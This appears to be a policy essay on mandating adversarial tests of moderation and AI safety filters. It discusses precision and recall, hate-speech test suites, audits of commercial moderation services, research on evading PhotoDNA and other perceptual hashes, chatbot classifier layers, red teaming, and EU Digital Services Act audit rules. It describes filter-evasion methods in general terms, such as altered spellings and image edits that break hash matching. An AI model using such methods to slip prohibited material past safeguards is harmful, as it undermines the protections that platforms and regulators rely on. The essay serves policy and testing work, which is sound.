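# Should regulators require adversarial testing of automated moderation and safety filters?

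## What automated filters do and what an adversarial test adds

An automated filter is a computer system that decides whether to block a piece of content, remove it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Social networks and video sites use moderation filters to check what their users post. Companies that offer chatbots use AI safety filters to check what people type into a model and what the model writes back, and the term also covers the refusals they train into the model itself. All these companies have little choice but to automate because they handle so much content. By late 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. That figure comes from the company's Oversight Board and is cited in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator.

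Some people try to get past moderation and safety filters by altering a picture, rewording a post or rephrasing a request until the forbidden material goes through. In an adversarial test, a tester does the same and counts how often the filter fails. Whether the law should require such tests depends first on how the filters work and how much ordinary testing already reveals about them.

### From input to decision

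Hash matching finds copies of material that somebody has already identified as illegal or harmful. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so the method catches only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar fingerprints to similar images. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example in which a program turns a picture grey, shrinks it, cuts it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, producing 25 digits. When a user uploads a picture, the service computes its digits, measures how much they differ from each fingerprint in a database, and declares a match if the difference is below a set limit. The service compares whole images rather than what they depict, so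 two near-identical photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. Hash matching also misses new material until somebody adds it to the database.

Classifiers handle new material. Developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it infers the rule from these examples without being given the policy itself. For each item, it outputs a score indicating its confidence that the item breaks the rules. According to Ofcom, a post on a typical platform first goes through database matching and then appears online, usually within seconds, and the classifier scores it shortly before or after it appears. A very high score can trigger automatic removal, while a middling score puts the post in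 a queue for human moderators. The post may stay visible while it waits for review, perhaps with reduced prominence.

A newer kind of filter uses a language model to apply a written policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version tested at Meta, in which the prompt combines an instruction, the policy text and the post, and the model returns the probability that the post violates the policy. Engineers then use a separate set of labelled posts to choose a threshold that meets their error targets. ShieldGemma, a Google model and one of those audited in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), derives its probability from the relative weight it puts on "Yes" and "No", and uses a threshold of 0.5.

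A platform can rewrite the policy that a model reads and apply it at once, whereas an ordinary classifier needs retraining. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, and that the model's reasoning is slow and expensive. For risks such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and uses the reasoning model only on the content that classifier flags. Liu and colleagues found that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the scores cluster near 0 and 1 and moving the threshold changes little. They smoothed the scores by averaging over several runs. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt cannot govern a model's behaviour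 absolutely. If they are right, this limit is more basic, and reading a platform's written policy is a poor way to find out what its filter does.

In a chatbot, these parts are layered. The model is trained to refuse some requests, an input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the reply. Anthropic built a system of this kind, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that on chemistry-related questions the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of queries that the model had not itself refused. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a cascade of two classifiers. In a trial on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of all queries, against 0.38% for the earlier system. Both overall rates are averages over all traffic, and most people never ask a chatbot about chemistry, so chemists are wrongly blocked far more often than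 the averages suggest.

### Thresholds and rare violations

Each of these filters has a threshold, and moving it trades one kind of error for another. Lowering the score at which a platform removes posts, or loosening the similarity limit in hash matching, catches more violating posts but also more lawful ones. Raising the score has the opposite effect. No setting eliminates both errors as long as the scores of lawful and violating posts overlap. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary, describes each false alarm as collateral damage to legitimate speech and says it may not take many to make the interference with free expression disproportionate.

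An invented example shows how to measure the two errors. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 1,000 of them break the rules. The filter flags 542 posts, of which 520 break the rules and 22 do not.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are violating: 520/542, or 96%.
- Recall is the share of violating posts that the filter catches: 520/1,000, or 52%.
- Accuracy is the share of all posts that the filter judges correctly. It got 520 violating posts and 998,978 lawful ones right, so accuracy is 999,498/1,000,000, or 99.95%.

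A filter can therefore be 99.95% accurate while missing almost half of what it is meant to catch, because 999 of every 1,000 posts are lawful and nearly all of its accuracy comes from leaving those posts alone. The table compares this filter with the same filter at a lower threshold (the numbers are again invented) and with no filter at all.

| Setting | Violating posts caught | Lawful posts flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
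|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 520 | 22 | 96% | 52% | 99.95% |
| Lower threshold | 800 | 1,200 | 40% | 80% | 99.86% |
| No filter | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.90% |

The filter has higher accuracy when switched off than at a setting that catches four out of five violations. Anyone reading platforms' published figures should therefore ask for both precision and recall, since a platform can raise either one by letting the other fall.

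Real filters show the same pattern. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and judged 27 of them unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on this sample, meaning that everything it flagged was unsafe but it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. The best language model, given the full written policy, reached a recall of 0.67, but its precision was 0.55, so almost half of what it flagged was fine. With so few unsafe posts in the sample, catching one more would raise recall by nearly four percentage points.

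Recall is harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can measure precision by checking only what the filter flagged, but to measure recall they must also look for what it missed, which means reading many innocent posts when violations are rare. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) therefore says that proper quality checks are likely to include human review of undetected content as well as detected content.

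### Tests, red teams and audits

An accuracy test runs a filter on ordinary samples that nobody has altered to fool it, and produces figures like the ones above. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* reports this kind of test for Microsoft's widely used hash function for child abuse images. The study measures how often unrelated images collide and whether the hash survives standard image operations, and it explicitly excludes security attacks. "Robustness" in the title therefore refers to surviving those standard operations, not to resisting evasion.

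An adversarial test measures robustness in that second sense. It needs a threat model, a description of who the evader is, what they know and how much effort they can make. Without one, the result has no clear meaning, because almost any filter will withstand an amateur who makes little effort, but few will withstand an expert with unlimited time. The usual output is an attack success rate, the share of test items that get past the filter within a stated number of attempts.

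Red teaming overlaps with this and is harder to define. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term from American war games, in which some of the military's own people played the enemy (red for the Soviet Union), to cybersecurity. For AI models, Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) describes a team that sets objectives, writes attack prompts, studies which ones produce harmful output, and acts on the findings. The team changes its attacks as it learns, whereas a benchmark test puts the same fixed prompts to every model. Red teaming is therefore good at finding weaknesses nobody had listed in advance, but Ofcom notes that two exercises with different attacks do not yield comparable results.

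A statute that said only "conduct red teaming" would let a company comply with an afternoon of testing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) criticises the definition of red teaming in a 2023 US presidential order, since rescinded, because it did not even specify which kinds of undesirable behaviour testers should look for. RAND's *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* also found that the term was used loosely, and called red teaming one tool among several, "not a governance mechanism in itself".

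A compliance audit checks whether the company did what the law, or its own commitments, required. Auditors work largely from documents, logs and interviews, and they may commission tests but don't have to. A company can pass by having a sound procedure, following it and keeping good records, even if no outsider has tried to get forbidden material past the filter.

### Why ordinary samples flatter a filter

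Accuracy tests measure how well a filter performs on a sample of posts. Evaders look for the filter's weaknesses rather than drawing posts from that sample, and a classifier is likely to be weakest where it had few training examples.

Repetition also helps the evader. If a filter catches 95% of ordinary violating posts, and each reworked version of a post has an independent 5% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumption favors the filter, since a real evader learns something from each refusal and can share a method that works. Platforms, however, suspend accounts that keep offending. A test's result therefore depends a good deal on how many attempts it allows.

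For example, Ofcom considers the perceptual hashes used in hash matching excellent at surviving everyday edits, such as a change of file format, some loss of quality or a small added logo. But deliberate manipulation can stop the hash from matching while leaving the picture looking the same to a person. A service that tested only everyday edits could therefore honestly report excellent results. However, the attacks Ofcom reviewed came from research settings, and many required knowledge of the hash function or of an entry in the database, so an evader's success can depend on what they know. In 2022, evidence on whether these attacks would work at scale was lacking.

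Filters can fail even when no one is trying to evade them, if the material differs from what their developers expected. On the Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that a specialised AI safety model scored 0.14 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the general model it came from scored 0.44. Supplying the full platform policy did not close the gap.

An adversarial test on its own rewards over-blocking, because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Any sensible test of resistance to evasion therefore has to run alongside a check that the filter lets lawful material through.

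### What the law could require

Lawmakers have four broad options. The first is to impose no testing duty. Companies already have commercial and reputational reasons to test, as Gillespie and colleagues observe of AI developers. By 2024 every major developer claimed to do some red teaming, according to Ofcom. The weakness is that the company chooses the threat model, the tester and which results to publish.

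Under a duty to test internally, services would at least have to do the work and leave a record. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went before Parliament in June 2026, contains a similar duty. Services using perceptual hash matching against intimate image abuse would have to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", review it at least every six months and record how they struck it. The factors they must weigh include the service's risk of harm and its share of false positives, but not deliberate evasion, so a service could comply fully without ever trying to defeat its own filter.

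A third option is a duty to admit outside testers. This would address the conflict of interest directly. It would also give access to civil society groups and researchers, some of whom, Ofcom found, cannot currently carry out independent assessments of AI models. But it raises the hardest practical questions, about who qualifies, what they may see, and how to keep a working method of evasion from leaking.

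The most demanding option is a duty to reach a set score. Under Ofcom's 2026 advice to the British government on technology for detecting terrorism and child abuse material, developers seeking accreditation would need 80 out of 100 on performance metrics. The marks come from an audit-based assessment of the developer's evidence, so a score of 80 does not mean that the technology detects 80% of the target material, and it does not measure performance under attack. Ofcom declined to recommend independent performance testing, partly to avoid cost and complexity. A robustness score would need an agreed threat model and a tester to apply it. The test would also need regular revision, since developers can tune a filter to a known test and evaders can use methods it does not cover.

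## What outside tests of moderation filters have found

Requiring companies to admit outside testers is worthwhile only if those testers find weaknesses that the companies' own accuracy figures don't show. Researchers have tested moderation filters from outside for years and keep finding such weaknesses. But most of them used unusual material rather than material altered to beat a particular filter, so their results are only partly relevant to deliberate evasion.

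### Test suites for hate speech

Developers usually test a hate speech filter on part of a labelled collection that they set aside before training. If the collection has gaps, the test part has the same gaps, and the score comes out too high. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) instead used functional testing, a method from software engineering in which each small test checks one ability. They reviewed earlier research and asked 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong. They then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short English texts. Eighteen of the tests contain different forms of hate, including five with altered spellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

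The team ran the suite on two academic classifiers and two commercial products, including Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. In December 2020 Perspective detected 98.6% of the texts that openly expressed hatred of a group, but 68% to 89% of the texts in each of the five altered-spelling categories. One of the academic classifiers detected 89% of open hatred but 44% of texts with the spelling change it handled worst. These changes take a writer almost no effort, and nobody adapted them to the filter under test, so a persistent evader could probably do better.

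Perspective did worse on the harmless texts. It passed only 16% to 18% of the posts that denounced hate by quoting or mentioning it, and only 4% of those that negated a hateful statement. A test with only the hateful texts would have made Perspective look close to adequate, because it caught 89.5% of them. The other product, SiftNinja, made the opposite error, passing 87% of the harmless texts but catching 9% of the hateful ones.

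Röttger and colleagues warn against reading too much into a good result on one of their tests, because it shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The test texts average nine words and include no surrounding conversation. The set is also fixed, so it doesn't reflect later changes in how people write.

Röttger and others later extended the method to ten languages in *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), with up to 27 tests in each. The most recent successor, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), covers smaller languages, with 13,579 test cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, checked by native speakers. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues tested twelve language models, since superseded, on these cases and on an older set in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singapore's English-based Singlish. On F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, the best model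 (OpenAI's o3) ranged from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. Four of the smaller open models scored below 60 in Tagalog. Before any further training, the models did worst on posts that repeat hateful words to condemn them, a kind of post that Perspective had also mostly misjudged in 2020.

The team then trained the nine open models further on labelled posts, mostly from social media. One model's Tagalog score rose by almost 16 points, but seven of the nine got worse in Mandarin, one of them by 12 points. Ng and colleagues suspect this is because the Mandarin tests include deliberately disguised text, which the training posts may have lacked. If so, an update that improves a filter on ordinary posts can make it easier to evade, and a test result may no longer hold after the next update.

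For the four new languages, however, the suite barely tests evasion. The team dropped spelling variations to make translation easier. It also left for future work sentences that mix two languages, which it calls a frequent evasion tactic. A platform's filter could therefore do well on the Thai or Tagalog cases and still be largely untested against evasion.

### Audits of commercial moderation services

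Many websites use an outside moderation service to filter text. The site sends the text to the service, receives one or more scores, and decides what score is high enough to act on. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five of these services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They could not see inside any of the systems and worked only from the inputs and outputs. Besides costing money, the audit was slow because some services accepted only one query a second. One part needed two weeks of continuous requests.

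They used four labelled collections of English text, and the table gives their results on two. The first holds 50,000 longer comments in which the hate is explicit. The second holds 33,000 items in which it is mostly implicit, meaning that the writer conveys contempt through stereotype or insinuation, without slurs.

| Service | Explicit hate missed | Harmless text flagged (explicit set) | Implicit hate missed | Harmless text flagged (implicit set) |
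|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Google | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. Google's service had low miss rates, but it flagged at least half of the harmless text. On a third collection, which contained partly machine-written implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hate and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless text.

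Hartmann and colleagues traced much of this to the names of groups. When they swapped one group's name for another in otherwise unchanged sentences, terms for gay and transgender people raised the hate score in all five services. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. A filter that relies on these names blocks harmless mentions of a group and misses hate that avoids the group's usual name.

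The team also read 1,086 missed items by hand to see why the filters had missed them. Altered spelling explained at most 3% of the misses for any service. That figure may be low because the collections weren't built around altered spellings and contained few of them.

The companies' own statements are broadly consistent with these findings. Jigsaw reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. AUC is the probability that the filter scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The audit reproduced 0.97 on a collection that Jigsaw had released, but found between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three collections. Jigsaw's figure was therefore accurate for one kind of material, and customers with another kind could not rely on it. Jigsaw also advises against acting on the scores without human oversight, and Google tells customers in its documentation not to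 depend on its scores for accuracy.

A moderation service is one part of a website's moderation process, and the audit could not cover the rest. A website may choose a different threshold, add human review or look at an account's history. The threshold alone can greatly affect accuracy. On the machine-written collection, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 but classified only 62% of items correctly, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught much of what it missed.

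### One filter, two results

Ofcom, Britain's regulator, also tested Perspective for its *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), using HateXplain, a labelled collection of posts from Twitter and from Gab, a smaller social network. Of the posts Perspective flagged, 79% were hateful (its precision), but it caught only 13% of the hateful posts (its recall). A classifier that academics had trained on similar posts scored 78% on both measures.

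Hartmann's team ran the same service on posts from the same collection and found that it caught 79% of the hate but wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless posts. The filter therefore looks aggressive in this test, although it looked cautious in the other, where it let almost everything through.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams used the filter at different settings. Perspective returns several scores, including ones for toxicity, insults and attacks on identity. Hartmann's team took the highest of those that matched the collection's definition of hate. Ofcom does not state which threshold it used, but a strict one would produce the pattern it found, with few posts flagged and most of those flagged correctly. The teams may also have selected or labelled the posts differently. The results could differ this much without either team having made a mistake. But if a law only required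 a company to report its filter's recall, the company could honestly report either 13% or 79%, so any testing duty has to specify the threshold and the sample in advance.

Ofcom wanted to warn researchers against using ready-made classifiers to measure hate without first checking them, not to rate Perspective, which it says might do far better on other text. The rival classifier also had an advantage because its developers had trained it on the same kind of posts.

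### Altered images and hash matching

Hash matching has become more important to regulators. Ofcom announced in *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (May 2026) that certain sites and apps should use it to detect intimate images shared without consent. The value of hash matching depends on whether a slightly changed copy of an image still matches.

In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Martin Steinebach made eleven altered copies of each of 2,000 photographs of people in similar poses. He considers a matching limit between 150 and 175 a good compromise between missed copies and false alarms. Within that range, about 99% of the recompressed or resized copies matched. After another simple edit that barely changes what a viewer sees, 16% matched at the stricter limit and 56% at the looser one, and none matched after a stronger version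 of the same edit.

Picture size changed the result. When Steinebach repeated the milder edit on 40,000 photographs, most of them larger, 87% to 95% of the copies matched at the same limits. The edit affected a fixed number of pixels, so it altered a smaller share of a larger picture. A single percentage for "robustness to editing" would not show this effect of size.

Loosening the limit to 300 helped only a little. The share of strongly edited copies that matched rose to 38%, but 0.6% of the original pictures now also matched a different photograph. Services that check huge numbers of images could not review that many false alarms. Steinebach contrasts his results with a claim by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2% of known images and raises less than one false alarm in a trillion. He thinks such rates could hold for at most a limited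 range of alterations.

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, studied six other methods, including Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. They applied seven everyday edits to each of 250,000 photographs and measured what share of the digits in the hash changed. Identical hashes score 0, and those of two unrelated pictures score about 0.5. Heavy compression changed PDQ's hashes by 0.01 on average. The most damaging edit changed them by 0.50, making them as different from the originals' hashes as those of random photographs. NeuralHash's hashes changed by 0.28 under the same edit, and it performed best overall. McKeown and Buchanan did not set a limit for how close two hashes must be to match, so their results don't show how often a filter would miss an altered copy. They left out PhotoDNA because Microsoft does not make it freely available.

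Some of these weaknesses are easy to repair. McKeown and Buchanan suggest that a service could correct for the two worst edits before it computes the hash. Steinebach cites a Microsoft note from June 2023 saying that an update to PhotoDNA handles two simple edits that his analysis suggested would defeat the older version. This is good evidence for outside testing, since a careful operator can learn what to fix from a published weakness of this kind. Because filters are updated, older test results may describe a version that some services no longer run.

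Tests with everyday edits are a poor measure of how well a filter withstands an attacker who studies the hash. *Needle In A Haystack, Fast* (2022) found, as McKeown and Buchanan did, that methods based on neural networks handle large geometric changes best. But Struppek and colleagues, whose work McKeown and Buchanan describe, defeated NeuralHash with changes designed for the purpose. In another study McKeown and Buchanan review, Jain and colleagues attacked several methods on more than a million images without using knowledge of their inner workings. With any of these methods, an operator would have had to accept far too many false matches to catch the altered copies. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reaches a more favorable conclusion about PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, and attributes their robustness partly to random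 variation in how they generate hashes.

Such disagreements are hard to settle while each team picks its own pictures, edits and matching limits. *PHASER* (2024) notes that the field has no common framework for evaluating perceptual hashes. All these teams also tested copies of the software in a laboratory. A platform chooses its own matching limit, may process pictures first, and can run a classifier on whatever the hash misses, so a laboratory miss rate does not measure how often illegal pictures get through on a platform.

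### Tests on live platforms

Outsiders can rarely check a platform's real decisions because they can't see what it examined or what it decided to leave alone. Bluesky, however, publishes a stream of its moderation labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.6 million of the labels Bluesky applied to posts in 2025. To measure precision, they judged 1,000 labelled posts by hand and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of them. They agreed on every post labelled as pornography but on only 51% of those labelled rude. Many of the posts labelled rude were replies, which the researchers read without the conversation that Bluesky's moderators could see.

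To measure recall, the researchers judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones. Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. Bluesky caught six of the ten harmful posts in categories it labels automatically, mainly sexual and graphic pictures, but none of the 17 in categories that people label.

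Singh and colleagues attribute the second result to the fact that human moderators mostly look at what users report. Bluesky's transparency report confirms that the company applies the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats by hand. On such platforms, a filter's failure to flag a post is often not the final decision. In a Twitter experiment that Ofcom reviews, a user's report made the deletion of a hateful post 66% more likely.

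The team then investigated why the automated filter missed pictures. For each of 336 labelled pictures, they found the most similar unlabelled one among 40 million posts. Bluesky has published the rules that turn a commercial image classifier's scores into labels, so the researchers could rebuild the filter. Their copy flagged 93% of the labelled pictures, making it a good but imperfect substitute for the real system. It flagged 14% of the lookalikes. The researchers judged 36 of the unflagged lookalikes to be unsafe. In 22 cases the classifier had detected the problem but its score was below the threshold, and in 14 it had put the picture in a category that the rules don't cover.

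The users who posted the missed pictures may not have been trying to evade the filter, but the pictures show where someone who wanted to evade it would begin. The researchers could find them without designing any attacks because Bluesky had published both its decisions and its rules. An evader could do the same search with the same information.

Real users adapt to moderation. Ofcom's review cites a 2016 study of Instagram by Chancellor and colleagues, who found that communities promoting eating disorders changed their vocabulary to get around the platform's restrictions. The communities that did so also had more participation, but the study shows only a correlation. Such observations show that evasion happens outside laboratories, but not how often it succeeds, because researchers cannot count the attempts that the platform stopped.

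Submitting test material solves that problem. Researchers or campaign groups write posts or advertisements that plainly break a platform's rules, submit them and count how many the platform approves. Advertisements suit this method because a platform normally reviews them before they run, and the buyer can cancel an approved one before anybody sees it. These tests cover the whole approval process, including any human reviewers, which laboratory copies and audits of rented services cannot do.

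Suppose a group tests a platform with ten advertisements that it expects to slip through, and the platform approves eight. The group has shown that the platform would have accepted those eight, but not that it accepts 80% of violating advertisements. The platform can fairly answer that it keeps checking advertisements after approval, and a tester who cancels early never learns whether a later check would have worked. The test also can't measure over-blocking unless the group submits harmless advertisements as well. If the group disguised its advertisements, the approvals don't show that the disguise helped, because the platform might have approved the undisguised versions too. To find out, the group would have to submit both versions of each advertisement and compare the approval rates.

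## What the EU Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts more pressure on the largest services than outside researchers can, since researchers who test a moderation filter usually depend on what the platform publishes or sells, and the platform need not reply to them. Under the DSA, each of these services must assess its own risks every year and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, and the European Commission can fine it for falling short. The rules allow the auditor to try to get forbidden material past a filter. It is less clear whether they ever require the auditor to try, which depends on a few lines in a supplementary regulation about audits.

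### The yearly cycle

The strictest part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to very large services, meaning platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission decides which services qualify. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), a law professor's running summary, reports that the Commission's list includes TikTok, X, AliExpress and, since August 2026, ChatGPT.

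The cycle starts with a risk assessment under Article 34. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on its risks, a service must identify and analyse systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content. It must consider how its moderation systems influence those risks and analyse the effect of intentional manipulation, including fake accounts and automated abuse. Someone who disguises a post to beat a filter is arguably manipulating the service, so a careful assessment should cover evasion. But Article 34 does not prescribe a method, so a service can study evasion through user reports, past incidents and its moderators' experience without attacking its own filter.

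Under Article 35, the service must then reduce the risks it found, with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The Act lists eleven kinds of measure, including testing and adapting algorithmic systems. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring services to test their filters, but the listed measures are optional. A service could comply by hiring more moderators instead, if that reduced the risk enough.

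Article 15 also requires services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and Article 42 requires very large services to break these down by official EU language. The Act does not specify the sample or the threshold, and choices of this kind probably made the two tests of Perspective disagree. It also does not require an error rate for when people try to evade the filters. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that very large services publish these reports twice a year and that a common template has applied since July 2025. At the workshop, on 2 December 2026, the Commission, the services and national regulators were still discussing data quality and inconsistencies in how services report the data.

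Article 37 also requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the service's expense. The auditor's conclusion on each obligation can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the overall opinion is "positive", the service has a month to respond in an audit implementation report. It can reject any recommendation, including one to carry out adversarial testing, but it must then give reasons and describe what it will do instead.

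The service must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, along with the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and its reply to the audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Article 42 lets a service remove passages from the public version if they would expose serious security weaknesses, but the Commission still receives the full text. A service could therefore commission an adversarial test and report the results to the regulator without publishing a working way to evade its filters.

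The Commission can also gather its own evidence. It can demand information, interview people, inspect premises, appoint outside experts, and order a service to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. These powers would allow it to run adversarial tests itself or have experts run them. If it finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. As Peers notes, a service can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the final decision.

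### What auditors have to test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for auditors. Like other EU legislation, it begins with numbered recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules and help courts interpret them, but only the articles that follow create duties.

Recital 30 states that audit methods for algorithmic systems "should include tests" and gives examples. Auditors might gather information that the service has not documented, reproduce its accuracy figures, run tests in a simulated environment, or test the live system, "including through data scraping or adversarial testing". The recital therefore clearly supports an auditor who wants to attack a filter, but it also supports one who prefers to recalculate the service's accuracy figures.

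Article 10(5) requires the auditor to always test the service's internal controls, which are the measures the service uses to monitor and ensure its own compliance. To assess compliance with the obligation itself, the auditor must always analyse the available information, including information about algorithmic systems, but is required to run tests only where there are "reasonable doubts" or where the auditor thinks a test necessary.

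For a moderation filter, an internal control might be a monthly review in which staff check a sample of the filter's decisions. The auditor must test whether that review works, for example by choosing some months and confirming that staff did the checks and acted on the results. Testing whether the filter catches illegal posts is a separate step, which an auditor with no doubts may skip.

The regulation defines a test broadly, as "measurements, experiments or other checks" by which the auditor assesses compliance. Running a filter on ordinary posts and counting its errors would qualify, so the definition alone does not require adversarial testing, even when an auditor has to test a filter.

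The service also influences the standard that the auditor applies. Article 5 requires the service to give the auditor, before the audit begins, the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, along with all its present and past measurements. Under Article 10(2), the auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information, and also sets a materiality threshold, the size of error that would change the conclusion.

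Suppose a marketplace sets a benchmark for its counterfeit filter to catch 90% of the counterfeit listings in a monthly sample, and the filter catches 94% (both figures are invented). The auditor could check how staff drew the sample, repeat the calculation and confirm that the monthly review works as described. The marketplace would have met its benchmark even though nobody had tried to disguise a counterfeit listing. If the auditor thought the benchmark should cover disguised listings too, Article 8 provides for a remark, which changes the audit conclusion from "positive" to "positive with comments", but both conclusions mean that the service complied.

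However, the auditor does not have to accept such a benchmark. Criteria defined "on the basis of" a service's benchmarks need not be identical to them, and under recital 22 the auditor must design the methods without influence from the service. Article 14 also requires the auditor to assess whether the measures are effective and to compare how the service dealt with each risk before and after introducing them. An auditor who found that the marketplace's filter missed most disguised counterfeits could therefore judge it ineffective and give a negative conclusion. The regulation does not explain what an auditor should do when a filter meets the service's benchmark but seems ineffective. A cautious auditor will probably prefer the benchmark, which is easier to defend to a client than a personal judgment about effectiveness.

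The rules on access are generous by comparison. Services must give auditors the data, computer systems, test environments and staff they need, and must help them carry out tests. The regulation treats errors in a test environment supplied by the service as possible misstatements, just as it does false figures. The auditor's report must describe every test planned before the work began, and attach the documentation and results of those carried out. Anyone reading a full report should therefore be able to tell whether the auditor tested a filter adversarially or only reviewed documents about it.

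### The case for a stricter reading

On its face, the law permits adversarial testing but does not plainly require it. There are three serious arguments that it does require it, at least for some services.

Article 34 requires a service to consider manipulation, and Article 35 requires it to take effective measures. The auditor must decide with reasonable assurance whether those measures work, based on evidence that is relevant and sufficient under Article 11. If evasion is a serious risk for a service, results from unaltered posts are not sufficient evidence, so the auditor would have to consider an adversarial test "necessary" under Article 10(5) and would not be free to skip it.

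But Article 14, which contains the question about effectiveness, again requires tests of mitigation measures only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks tests are necessary. That condition would have no purpose if judging effectiveness always required a test. An auditor can also find other evidence about evasion, such as records of how long disguised material stayed online. Under Article 8(8), an auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance may simply explain why in the report.

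A filter that removes illegal posts fits more naturally among a service's mitigation measures, where testing is conditional, than among its internal controls, where testing is compulsory. Article 14 separates the controls that monitor mitigation measures from the measures themselves. One could argue that the filter is itself a control, because the definition covers any measure a service uses to ensure compliance and, under recital 28, algorithmic systems can be part of a service's controls. That argument is stronger for software that a service uses to check its filter.

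The best argument concerns the meaning of "reasonable doubts". Under Article 10(4), these "shall be deemed to arise" where outside sources point to audit risks, meaning risks that the auditor will reach a wrong conclusion. This applies even if the auditor personally has no doubts. The sources named include Commission guidance and the yearly reports of the European Board for Digital Services, the board of national regulators. One such report is the *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). If one of these sources reported that sellers on a marketplace routinely evaded its checks, the marketplace's auditor would have reasonable doubts as a matter of law and would have to run tests. Because the doubts would concern evasion, testing only ordinary listings would not produce relevant evidence.

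This reading fits the text well, but it applies only when an outside source gives specific reasons to doubt a particular service's compliance. A general warning that people evade filters would probably not be enough, because otherwise auditors would have to test every filter every year and the condition would again be pointless. Auditors would also still have to choose the threat model, the number of attempts and the passing score themselves.

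Two more recitals support testing in particular areas. Under Recital 24, auditors checking the protection of minors should assess whether a service can detect "adversarial use". Recital 25 covers applications built on large language models, including chat functions. Auditors should first examine the service's controls over these applications and choose tests according to how robust those controls are. Their methods should include tests of the system itself. Neither recital creates a separate duty, but they make it harder to defend a chatbot audit that relied on documents alone.

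The most defensible reading is that auditors may always use adversarial tests, and must use them when there is specific evidence that people are evading a service's filter and no other evidence would settle the matter. A legislature that wanted these tests every year would need to put that in the law, because the services choose and pay their auditors, who have little reason to adopt the stricter reading themselves.

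### What the Commission's guidelines recommend

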